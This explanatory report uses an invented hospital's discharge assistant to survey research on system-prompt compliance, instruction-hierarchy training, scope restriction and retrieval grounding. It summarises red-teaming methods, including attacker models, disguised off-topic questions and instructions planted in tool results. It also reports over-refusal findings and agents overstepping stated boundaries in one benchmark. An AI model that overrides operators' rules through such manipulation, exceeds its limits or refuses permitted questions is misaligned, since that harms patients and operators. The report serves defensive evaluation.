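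Another 504 cases included 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Mu and colleagues had trained to follow system prompts, more examples led to more failures when they were spread over several turns of conversation, but not when they were all in one long message. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. After several turns of doing something else, the model seems to continue that pattern in its next answer.

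This matters for a patient who asks fifteen questions about parking and showering and then mentions breathlessness in the sixteenth. By then the conversation contains fifteen short, friendly answers without a warning. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SysBench, which also found that system prompts are brittle in realistic multi-turn conversations. Some of the tests described below use only single messages, so they probably overstate how well an assistant would perform in long conversations.

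### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace introduced instruction-hierarchy training in 2024. Until then, models had largely learned to follow instructions wherever they appeared. Wallace's team generated synthetic conversations in which instructions of different rank conflicted, and trained the model to follow the higher-ranked one. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it receives a score for each answer it produces. OpenAI kept the data private.

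*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current order of priority, which adds the application developer's message to the 2024 order of system, user and tool results. The developer's message ranks below OpenAI's own system message and above the user's. Most people call an operator's standing instructions a system prompt, but in this order they belong to the second rank.

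The rule is precise enough to write down. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of rank *i*, counting from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that intersection contains any answer, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should obey a lower-priority instruction whenever some answer can satisfy it along with every higher-priority instruction, and ignore it otherwise. If the patient with the swollen calf asks for two sentences, the model can give the warning in two sentences. If he asks for a yes or a no, the model should ignore that request because a one-word answer can't include the warning.

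The rule does not solve two of the hospital's problems. It ranks messages against each other, so it cannot settle a conflict between "Be brief" and the emergency instruction, which are in the same message. It also removes only what is strictly incompatible. The old leaflet's advice to phone the ward between nine and five does not contradict the emergency number, so a model may include both, and the patient may phone the ward instead.

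Training a model on this rule is difficult because shortcuts can earn a high score. For example, a model that refuses whenever a password appears will protect every password but be useless. Guo and colleagues therefore use tasks that are easy in themselves, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing valid JSON, a structured data format. Each task consists of a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a small program that grades the answer. During training, a second model acts as an attacker. It writes a message for the slot, checks whether the model under training broke the high-ranking instruction, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The model under training then answers the final message several times, and the program's grades determine how its weights change. Some tasks contain harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and refusing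 these counts as a failure.

The researchers applied this to GPT-5 Mini. Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the application developer's message | 83% | 95% |
| Realistic system prompts from Mu and colleagues, handwritten cases | 82% | 89% |
| The same prompts with distracting examples | 88% | 95% |
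| Formatting rules in the system prompt, with no conflict | 92% | 96% |
| People who adapt their attacks to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Chat answers that beat those of an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

The last row shows a drawback, and a separate score for users' preferences also fell, from 0.46 to 0.40. When the system prompt contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour dropped from 6.6% to 0.7%, which suggests that training on the kiwi and JSON tasks carries over to more serious instructions. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own researchers, and some of it from internal tests. The researchers chose only tasks that a program can grade, so this kind of training cannot include judging whether a patient's description amounts to an emergency.

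*HIPO* (2026) changes a different part of the method by making compliance with the system prompt a constraint on training. A judge model scores usefulness to the user and compliance separately, and training maximises average usefulness while keeping average compliance above a threshold. A penalty grows when compliance falls below the threshold and shrinks when compliance is comfortably above it. The paper describes this as a way to guarantee compliance, but the average can stay above the threshold even if the model fails to comply for some patients, and the guarantee also depends on the judge model's scores.

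Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, split each task into a goal and the constraints on how to carry it out. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no examples in which two messages have conflicting goals. Adding such examples improved adherence in two open models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, on realistic tasks that were not in their training data. The hospital's hardest cases seem closer to conflicts between goals than to conflicts between formats, since the system prompt is meant to get the patient to seek help and the patient wants to know what is wrong with his calf.

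An operator can do some of this training on an open model. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 real system prompts, had another model write about ten user messages for each, and trained Llama 3.1 8B first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Training on the pairs helped most. Afterwards the small model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on all of their benchmarks, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini with its own instruction hierarchy. However, this takes more work than prompting alone, because the operator has to maintain a model as well as a prompt.

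### How well the models of 2026 comply

The broadest independent test comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) ran 32 model configurations five times each through 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 contain a conflict. In some of these, the user contradicts the system prompt, either openly or with an innocent request that leads to the same breach. In others, content returned by a tool contradicts it. Some system prompts are single lines, and others describe a company in health, finance or retail. Software grades what it can, and judge models grade the rest.

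Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when the user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when the conflicting instruction came through a tool. Models that did well on one did not always do well on the other. The tool figure matters to the hospital because its leaflets also reach the model as retrieved text. However, the scenarios contain instructions planted to change the model's behaviour, which is a harsher test than an outdated sentence in a leaflet.

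If these rates applied to the invented hospital's 200 emergencies a month, 84.6% would mean about 31 missed warnings and 97.8% would mean 4 or 5. The hospital tolerates at most 2. The real number of misses should be lower, since most patients who describe an emergency don't also argue against the warning. But the rates vary so much between configurations that the choice of model may matter more than anything the hospital writes in the prompt.

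The 45.8% for GPT-4o mini and the 84.6% from 2026 come from tests with different conflicts and grading methods, so the difference between them does not measure how much models have improved since 2024. The best like-for-like evidence is Guo and colleagues' comparison of one model before and after training, which found a gain of ten points, but this measures the effect of a training method rather than two years of progress. Still, the best configurations of 2026 clearly obey system prompts in the great majority of direct conflicts, and the 2024 rates are out of date as a description of them.

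Studies of safety instructions still lack important measurements. McCauley and colleagues use one user message per scenario, so they don't test long conversations. Neither they nor Guo and colleagues had clinicians judge whether a patient who described an emergency got the right warning. No one in this literature has repeated the experiment of Weissman and colleagues on a current model with the instruction in a real system prompt. Repeating it would take little work, but the result is hard to predict. Better hierarchy training should make a model follow the FDA's criteria more often, and it might then withhold the advice to give naloxone.

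### When patients phrase the same request differently

A single adherence rate also doesn't show how much adherence depends on the user's wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on IFEval, a well-known test with 541 requests, such as one for a blog post of at least 400 words. Newer models score so highly on IFEval that it hardly distinguishes them. The researchers produced nine variants of each request. Three reworded it, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

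They then counted a case as passed only if the model got all ten versions right. For *k* versions with answers *y*₁ to *y*ₖ,

reliable@*k* = 1 if every one of *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ passes, and 0 otherwise,

and the model's score is the average over the 541 cases. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Original requests | All ten versions (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
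| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% |

GPT-5 had the best score of the 46 models. It passed all ten versions in 78.4% of cases, compared with the 66% or so expected if it had passed each version independently with a probability of 95.9%. This suggests that failures cluster in certain requests. Compliance also varied greatly with the kind of instruction. When a request required a postscript, the test's closest equivalent to a compulsory warning, GPT-5 complied in 99.2% of versions and in all ten versions of 92% of cases. When a request required an answer entirely in capitals, those figures were 80.4% and 44%.

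The researchers had the software choose the most probable token each time, so random sampling didn't cause these failures. In a separate experiment, they used random sampling and ran the same original request ten times. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten runs in 85.6% of cases, but passed all ten when given different versions of the request in only 71.0%. A tester at the hospital who types the question about the swollen calf ten times will therefore overestimate the system's reliability. She needs to test the question as ten different patients would word it, including one who writes "leg's like a balloon and I'm puffing going up to bed".

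The test is a limited guide to safety. Its instructions concern format and appear in the user's message, and nobody graded the content of the answers. An automated check screened the new versions, but it may have missed some flawed ones. Format is the easy case, though, since a program can check whether an answer contains 400 words. A model that misses the required length when the number changes from 600 to 610 may well also fail when a user describes "chest pain" as "a tight band round my ribs".

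### Emphasis, order, examples and reminders

When an instruction fails, operators usually try to make it stronger. In one version of their test, Geng and colleagues added the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the model then obeyed the system prompt.

| Model | Short prompts, plain | Short prompts, emphasised | Longer prompts, plain | Longer prompts, emphasised |
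|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |

Emphasis helped in nearly every case, by up to 17.5 points, but it made no system reliable. For five of the six models, it helped less in the longer prompts, which are closer to what operators write. McCauley and colleagues found a similar result with 2026 models. They compared a plain rule with one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, and with a stricter version that prescribed the exact refusal. The stricter wording helped some models and not others, so operators have to test it on the model they use, and again when the supplier replaces that model.

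General appeals to follow instructions help less. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that in a 2025 benchmark, explaining the order of priority in the prompt helped little once instructions conflicted. Dong and colleagues found no gain from a system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions better. They also tried three personas, some of which lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One persona clearly hurt the small Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The default system prompt tended to do best. Operators of custom GPTs devote over 40% of their text to the assistant's role and identity, which may make some of their assistants worse at following instructions. The hospital could drop "friendly" from its prompt and see whether anything changes.

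The order of instructions has some effect. Dong and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, in which models often performed better when the hard constraints came before the easy ones. That is a reason to put the discharge assistant's emergency instruction, which requires judgement, before the one on tone. The evidence is weak, because the study concerned constraints in general and the benefit did not always appear, but the change is easy to make.

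The case for reminders rests mostly on analogy. An application can repeat the safety instruction after every patient message to keep it near the end of the text, which might counter the pattern that builds up over fifteen routine answers. None of the studies above tested this. Geng and colleagues did repeat the task, but not the rule, in both the system prompt and the user's message. GPT-4o then obeyed the system prompt less often in the short prompts (31.3% instead of 47.0%) and GPT-4o mini more often (54.2% instead of 42.7%). Mu and colleagues tried a technical equivalent of a reminder, which increases the weight of the system prompt inside the model while it generates the answer, and saw little improvement. They also asked the model to edit each answer to follow the system prompt better, with mixed results.

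Examples of correct warnings may also help a model follow its safety instructions, though this is only a reasonable guess. It is based on the distraction experiments, which show that worked examples in the conversation can lead a model away from its system prompt. The hospital could add three short exchanges in which a patient mentions an alarming symptom in passing and the answer opens with the emergency number. However, the model might then treat only cases that resemble the examples as emergencies.

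The evidence is clearest for the number of instructions. Mu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse as guardrails were added, even when the guardrails didn't conflict and nobody tried to trick the model. When a safety instruction is failing, it is worth deleting a few instructions that protect nobody before adding another sentence.

### Rewriting the emergency instruction

The discharge assistant's prompt contains this sentence: "If a patient describes chest pain, trouble breathing or heavy bleeding, first tell them to call the emergency number." A model may not count getting out of breath on the stairs as trouble breathing. "Be brief" and "Use only the passages supplied" both conflict with this instruction, the second because the search may return no passage about emergencies. The instruction also doesn't specify what the model should do when the patient only wants to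 know whether something is normal.

A better version might run as follows. The wording is invented, and clinicians would have to approve the list.

> **Emergencies**
>
> This rule overrides every other instruction in this prompt, including those to be brief and to use only the supplied passages. If the patient mentions any symptom below, even in passing or as a mild symptom, begin the answer with exactly this sentence: "This could be an emergency. Call the emergency number now."
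>
> - Chest pain, pressure or tightness
> - New breathlessness, at rest or on effort, for example on the stairs
> - Bleeding that soaks a dressing or does not stop
>
> Do this even if the patient asks for a short answer, asks only whether the symptom is normal, or says it has passed. Then answer the question.

The rule's opening settles conflicts within the prompt, which hierarchy training does not address. The list describes symptoms as patients experience them. The fixed sentence replaces a judgement with a task close to the postscript in Dong and colleagues' test, at least once the model has recognised the symptom. Ordinary software can check whether the sentence is there. The hospital should put the rule near the top of the prompt and remove some less important instructions to make room for it.

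In the conflicts that Geng and colleagues tested, stronger wording changed obedience by between 0 and 17.5 points, on models that are now old and rarely obeyed to begin with. A current model that already gives the warning in 95% of emergencies can improve by at most five points. The evidence gives the hospital reason to try the new wording, but not to assume that the rate has reached 99%, let alone the 99.6% needed to keep misses to two a month.

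The new version will also cause more false alarms. Many people are short of breath on the stairs six days after a knee operation, and most of them have no clot. If the rule sends too many of them to the emergency department, the hospital will have to narrow the list, and the narrower list will miss someone who needs emergency care.

The hospital should test the old and new wording on the same messages before choosing between them. Nurses can supply real descriptions of emergencies. Each description needs around ten phrasings, some placed at the end of a long, harmless conversation. The test should also include routine questions, to count false alarms. If both wordings fail on the same cases, the cause is probably the model or the search, and a third wording is unlikely to help.

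## Restricting what the application will answer

The discharge assistant's prompt also tells the model to decline questions unrelated to recovery. The hospital doesn't have to write leaflets for or test any subject that the assistant reliably declines. An operator can set such a limit in four ways, listed here from weakest to strictest. The example questions are invented.

| Restriction | How it works | Main cost | A question that defeats it |
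|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decline | The system prompt describes the scope and the model applies it | A few sentences | "For my recovery diary, list my rights to sick pay" |
| Router | A separate program compares each message with the scope before the model receives it | Building and tuning the router | "And the other leg?", which makes sense only after the previous message |
| List of permitted intents | A classifier matches each message to a listed purpose, such as asking when to shower, and the application declines the rest | Writing and updating the list | "When can I shower, and can my son finish my antibiotics?" |
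| Fixed answers | Software finds the closest question on file and shows the answer an expert wrote for it | Expert time for every answer | "Can I swim if the wound still weeps?", when the closest question on file is about a healed wound |

### How well models follow an instruction to decline

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction on its own in *OffTopicEval*. They define operational safety as a model's ability to accept or refuse questions appropriately once an operator has given it a specific purpose. A model that refuses everything or answers everything therefore fails.

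They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as BankHelper, which explains how to check a balance or activate a card, and MediScheduler, which books medical appointments and must not give medical advice. Each prompt is much longer than the hospital's single line. It lists what the assistant may and may not do, tells it how to resist manipulation, and gives it a sentence for declining and some sample exchanges.

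GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions for each assistant, and three people checked that each question was in scope. The out-of-scope questions were 3,351 short multiple-choice items from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law. A small model screened each item against the prompt of only one randomly chosen assistant, but all 21 assistants received the whole set, so a few items may have been in scope for some of them.

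Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote each of the 3,351 items to look like a proper request to each of the 21 assistants, which gave 70,371 disguised questions in English. Its instructions also required it to tell the assistant not to refuse. In one example, a problem about improper fractions became a request to classify a customer's "mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. Lei and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi.

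If *A* is the share of in-scope questions accepted, and *R* is the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions, the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99.5% of in-scope questions but refused an average of 13.5% of out-of-scope questions, so it scored 23.8% instead of the 56.5% that an ordinary average would give.

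| Model (English questions) | In-scope accepted | Plain out-of-scope refused | Disguised out-of-scope refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3% |
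| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.5% | 56.7% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8% |

In the paper's tables, Qwen3 30B scored 88.6% when it reasoned before answering. That is higher than Mistral's 80% and Qwen's 78%, which the abstract presents as the best results among open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Reasoning didn't help in general, though, and it cut Qwen3 32B's score from 71.6% to 34.2%. The "GPT models" in the abstract, which scored 62 to 73%, are OpenAI's two open-weight models, not GPT-5.

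Despite its high score, Mistral declines 26.9% of in-scope questions, so it would turn away about 2,500 of the invented hospital's 9,300 routine questions a month. Qwen3 235B has a lower score but would suit the hospital better, because its weakness is disguised questions and few patients would make up a pretext such as a compliance audit. Some patients do disguise questions unintentionally, though. For example, "I'm off my feet because of your operation, so does my employer have to pay me?" sounds like a question about recovery but is about employment law.

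The restriction can weaken further during a conversation. Lei and colleagues got an assistant for personnel questions to answer one disguised out-of-scope question, then asked it others. Llama 3.3 70B refused 99.6% of plain out-of-scope questions before this and 53.0% afterwards.

More detailed system prompts helped, up to a point. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18.4% of plain out-of-scope questions with only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, 84.6% with six, and 70.7% with all eight. Adding the fifth paragraph, which in the published example prompts contains the rules on resisting manipulation, raised the rate most. Mistral's acceptance rate for in-scope questions fell from 90.6% to 71.7% as its prompt grew, although Lei and colleagues conclude that length hardly affects in-scope answers.

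Nobody appears to have published OffTopicEval scores for 2026 models. *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot on a related problem, estimates that agents overstepped a stated boundary in 13% to 66% of runs, but it tested which actions they took while pursuing a goal, not which questions they answered.

### Restating the question or the system prompt

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that each add a short text after the user's message. The first tells the model to write the closest minimal version of the question and then decide whether to answer. The second tells it to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then decide. This second remedy is a reminder after every message, which the studies of safety instructions did not test.

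| Model (score, English) | No remedy | Question restated | System prompt restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.9% | 77.3% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 65.1% | 83.2% | 91.9% |
| Phi-4 15B | 71.9% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9% | 83.6% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.9% | 57.5% | 51.2% |

Restating the question gains up to 23 points and restating the system prompt up to 41, but both remedies can backfire. Restating the system prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse nearly every out-of-scope question, but it also cut the model's acceptance of in-scope questions from 96.7% to 56.6%. With the same remedy, Mistral 24B accepted only 18.6% of in-scope questions in Hindi. An operator who tests a reminder in English can't assume it works for patients who write in another language.

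Part of the gain may come from another instruction in the added text, which requires the model to begin its answer with "[Yes]" or "[No]". The model then has to decide whether the question is in scope before it starts to help. *PVDetector* (2026) used the same format with different system prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of MMLU questions, compared with 25.5% in OffTopicEval. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so this only hints that the format helps, but it is easy to try.

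The hospital would have to reword both remedies. A minimal version of the question about the swollen calf could easily be "Is swelling normal after knee surgery?", which leaves out the breathlessness. An instruction to forget the text above might also make the model ignore the leaflets, or the operation the patient mentioned ten messages ago.

### A router ahead of the model

A router, rather than the main model, can decide whether the application should answer a message. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built one at Singapore's Government Technology Agency for applications that have no users yet, and so no real messages to train on. They had GPT-4o generate over two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, half of them off-topic, and trained small classifiers on some of the pairs. Each classifier takes a system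 prompt and a user message and returns the probability that the message is off-topic. The application declines to answer if that probability is above a threshold set by the operator.

They compared the classifiers with simpler methods on about 17,000 held-out pairs.

| Method | Off-topic messages caught (recall) | Refusals that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o mini | 91% | 85% |
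| Instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini as a separate router | 99% | 95% |
| Trained classifier (cross-encoder) | 99% | 99% |
| Similarity threshold without training | 42% | 97% |

The trained classifier needs about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics card, so patients wouldn't notice the delay. These precision figures don't carry over to the invented hospital, because half of the test messages were off-topic, compared with only 5% of the hospital's. When a test has equal numbers of both kinds, a router with recall *r* and precision *p* wrongly declines a share *r*(1 − *p*)/*p* of the in-scope messages. For GPT-4o mini as a router, that is 0.99 × 0.05/0.95, or 5.2%. At that rate, it would wrongly decline 495 of the hospital's 9,500 in-scope messages (9,300 routine and 200 emergencies) each month, as many as it would correctly decline. The trained classifier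 would wrongly decline about 95.

If the router treated emergencies like other in-scope messages, GPT-4o mini would turn away about 10 emergencies a month and the trained classifier would turn away 2. The hospital tolerates 2 missed emergencies in total. Any check for emergencies therefore has to run before the scope check, or the assistant may tell a patient with a clot that it only discusses recovery.

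These conditions are also favourable because one model wrote both the training and the test messages. Chua and colleagues paired specialised system prompts with three collections of harmful requests from other sources, and the same classifier caught 74% to 83% of those requests. It also classifies each message alone, so a follow-up such as "And the other leg?" may look off-topic. The hospital could include the last few messages with the new one, but would have to test that separately.

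Operators can buy filters instead of building them, but most check for harmful content rather than off-topic requests. Neither of the two products described here would keep an assistant to the subject of wounds and tablets. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of harmful medical questions and 0.1% of harmless ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested Amazon's Bedrock guardrail against the professional rules of three American lawyers' associations. The guardrail caught 18% to 30% of requests that broke the rules and blocked 2% to 11% of those that didn't.

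### Permitted intents and fixed answers

A router of this kind estimates whether a message fits a description of the scope. The operator can instead list every purpose the application serves (its "intents") and have it decline any message that matches none of them. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that does this in a commercial system with tens of thousands of interactions a day. The system saves computation by leaving the final decision to a larger, fine-tuned language model only when the classifier is uncertain.

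To write the list, the hospital has to decide in advance what it is willing to answer, but the list can't grow indefinitely. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that all the language models it tested detected out-of-scope messages better when they had fewer intents to choose from. Many messages in its data also fitted more than one intent. If a patient asks about showering and about her son's antibiotics in one sentence, the message may match the showering intent, and the model then receives both questions.

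If the model writes none of the answers, it can't invent anything in them. Sato, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, built a system that gives fixed answers to people about to have a tooth out or a gastroscopy. Clinicians compiled about 4,000 phrasings of questions about extractions and 1,600 about gastroscopy. The software finds the question on file most similar to the patient's message, much as the discharge assistant finds its passages, and returns the clinicians' answer word for word if the similarity exceeds a threshold. When tested on 400 invented messages, half clinical and half small talk, it misclassified 7, about as many as GPT-4o did. A fixed reply took 0.1 seconds instead of the 8.5 seconds needed to generate one, and used about a seventy-fifth of the energy.

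Those 7 errors concern only whether a message was clinical, so they don't show how often a patient would get the right answer. The system also treats any message below the threshold as small talk and passes it to a small generative model. This is a safety gap, because the clinical questions most likely to reach that model are the ones nobody foresaw. Sato and colleagues set the threshold by maximising sensitivity + specificity − 1, which gives equal weight to missing a clinical question and to answering a greeting with medical advice. The hospital should set the threshold much lower and send unmatched messages to a nurse.

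Restricting answers mainly takes up experts' time. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) describes a hospital chatbot whose answers were verified by experts, on average 160 minutes after being sent to them. The experts marked 65.6% of the answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Some of their corrections were personal preferences. For example, the bot told a patient to continue a normal diet after surgery, and one expert changed this to avoiding oily food. A hospital has to settle such disagreements before fixing its answers in advance, and scripted replies can also be bad, as the example of Tessa shows.

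### What refusing too much costs

Some safeguards block a large share of harmless questions. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a guardrail used for comparison blocked 85 of 238 harmless questions (35.7%), while the paper's own system blocked one. Adding criminal-law terms to neutral questions caused many more false alarms in a model without special training. Patients write "overdose" when they have taken one paracetamol too many and "bleeding" when they mean a spot on the dressing, so a filter that reacts to such words will often misjudge their messages.

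Training a model to refuse some requests can make it refuse questions on subjects the operator never meant to restrict. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful political requests. In the configuration with the least unsafe behaviour, false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. Adding pairs of similar questions to the training data, one to answer and one to refuse, cut wrong refusals near the boundary between them from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The hospital isn't training a model, but it can put such pairs in its prompt and its tests, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with these tablets?", which is in scope, and "Can my husband take them?", which is not.

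None of these studies followed the people who were refused. Some will phone the ward, some will ask a general chatbot that doesn't have the hospital's leaflets, and some will do nothing. Without knowing what they did, nobody can say whether a cautious assistant makes patients safer overall. The hospital could learn a little by asking patients what they did in the week after a refusal.

### Narrow or broad

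The reasons for a narrow scope are partly practical, since clinicians can only check answers on subjects they know and the assistant can only draw on leaflets that exist. A narrow scope may also reduce the legal burden. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) analysed how European law applies to a chatbot for stroke survivors. They concluded that general health information will probably fall outside medical device rules, while answers tailored to the patient may count as suggesting treatment. Limiting the kind of answer can therefore matter more than limiting the subject. But it also makes the assistant less useful, because advice such as "Call the emergency number now" is valuable when it responds to what the patient has described.

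Lei and colleagues argue more generally that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that this is a sign of weakness against more serious breaches. Their own results cast some doubt on this. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 7.9% of plain exam questions but 78.0% of disguised ones, so its readiness to answer plain questions was a poor guide to how it handled manipulation.

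One argument for a broad scope is that patients' questions often cross departments. A woman recovering from surgery may ask about her blood pressure tablets, her low mood and her sick pay in one message, because she sees them all as part of recovery. Each limit the hospital sets on what the application will answer creates borderline questions, and the application will mishandle some of them, as may have happened when New York narrowed its chatbot.

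Much of this conflict disappears if the application tells users who can answer the questions it declines. A patient who is told "I can't advise on sick pay, but the hospital's social worker can, on this number" only has to make a phone call. Covering a wide range of topics then matters mainly for questions that nobody else will answer in time.

### Which questions get through

A restriction's refusal rate doesn't show how much harm its failures do. The Mayo Clinic study *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 83.3% and 93.3% for out-of-scope questions. With 500 such questions a month, the invented hospital's application would still answer about 84 at the lower rate and about 34 at the higher. The study had only 30 out-of-scope questions, so the two rates differ by three questions,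 which could be chance.

Suppose version A of the assistant refuses at the lower rate and version B at the higher. The split below is invented too.

| Out-of-scope question | Asked | Answered by version A | Answered by version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, recipes, television | 340 | 80 | 4 |
| Sick pay | 100 | 4 | 10 |
| Medicines for someone else | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 500 | 84 | 34 |

If one in ten answers about someone else's medicines is dangerous, version B gives two dangerous answers a month and version A gives none, even though version B has the better refusal rate. The pattern is plausible because a question about a child's fever is much closer to the assistant's proper work than a question about the weather. The Mayo Clinic's 30 questions wouldn't have revealed this pattern, since all were on non-clinical subjects such as weather, travel and finance.

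The hospital should therefore set a separate refusal target for each row and focus on the bottom two. For recipes, it can rely on the instruction in the prompt. For medicines meant for someone else, it needs a router tested on borderline cases and a refusal message written so that the parent of a feverish child knows whom to call that night.

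## Keeping answers true to the source documents

For questions that pass the scope restriction, the discharge assistant should give correct answers drawn from the hospital's leaflets, so its prompt includes the instruction "Use only the passages supplied." The assistant may not follow this instruction, and even when it does, its answer can be wrong because the search found the wrong passage or the leaflet is out of date.

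In 2024, *Hallucination-Free?* by Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval-augmented generation. Each tool gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support them, for between 17% and 33% of questions. Some companies had advertised such tools as free of invented citations. The products have changed since then, so those rates are out of date, but newer studies still find answers that depart from their sources.

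### Six steps from leaflet to answer

From September 2025 to January 2026, rheumatology patients in Germany could ask questions of ten chatbots, each covering a different disease. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes their retrieval settings in unusual detail. The settings below come from that paper, and the errors are invented examples involving the discharge assistant.

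Software first cuts each document into passages, and a badly placed cut can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage reads "Restart your blood thinner the morning after the operation" and the next begins "Patients with kidney disease should wait for a call from the ward", the search may return only the first. The German chatbots split their guidelines by section and subsection, which makes such cuts less likely but doesn't help when the exception is in another chapter.

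Before searching, the German system rewrote each follow-up question so that it made sense on its own, and a rewrite can drop a detail that matters, such as the breathlessness. The system then looked for passages that shared words with the question, which works well for drug names, and for passages with a similar meaning, which works well for paraphrases. Neither method reliably finds a passage that the patient doesn't know he needs, such as one about clots for the man with the swollen calf, who never mentions a clot. *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a general weakness of searching only once. The search misses documents that are relevant to the question but don't resemble it, and the model can't pause mid-answer to request what is missing. Newer systems let the model search repeatedly, but Mishra and colleagues warn that an early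 error can then carry through all the later rounds.

The system then ranked the passages by a weighted score:

score = 0.7 × similarity of meaning + 0.3 × similarity of wording

The system discarded passages with a similarity below 0.2 and kept at most eight of the rest. Suppose a passage on swelling scores 0.8 for meaning and 0.6 for wording, which gives 0.74 overall, and the leaflet on clots scores 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 0.38. The clot leaflet is well above the threshold, but it is still left out if eight passages about swelling, ice packs and stairs score higher. The formula doesn't account for danger, so the hospital can add a hard rule that inserts the page on warning signs into every prompt, whatever its score.

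Inserting more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also that the model will overlook it. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often ignored relevant material in the middle of a long input. The page on warning signs should therefore go at the beginning or the end.

When the model writes the answer, it can mix the passages with what it learned in training. Wilhelmi and colleagues set the software to almost always choose from the most probable tokens. That setting doesn't ensure that the answer comes from the passages, because the most probable tokens may reflect the model's training.

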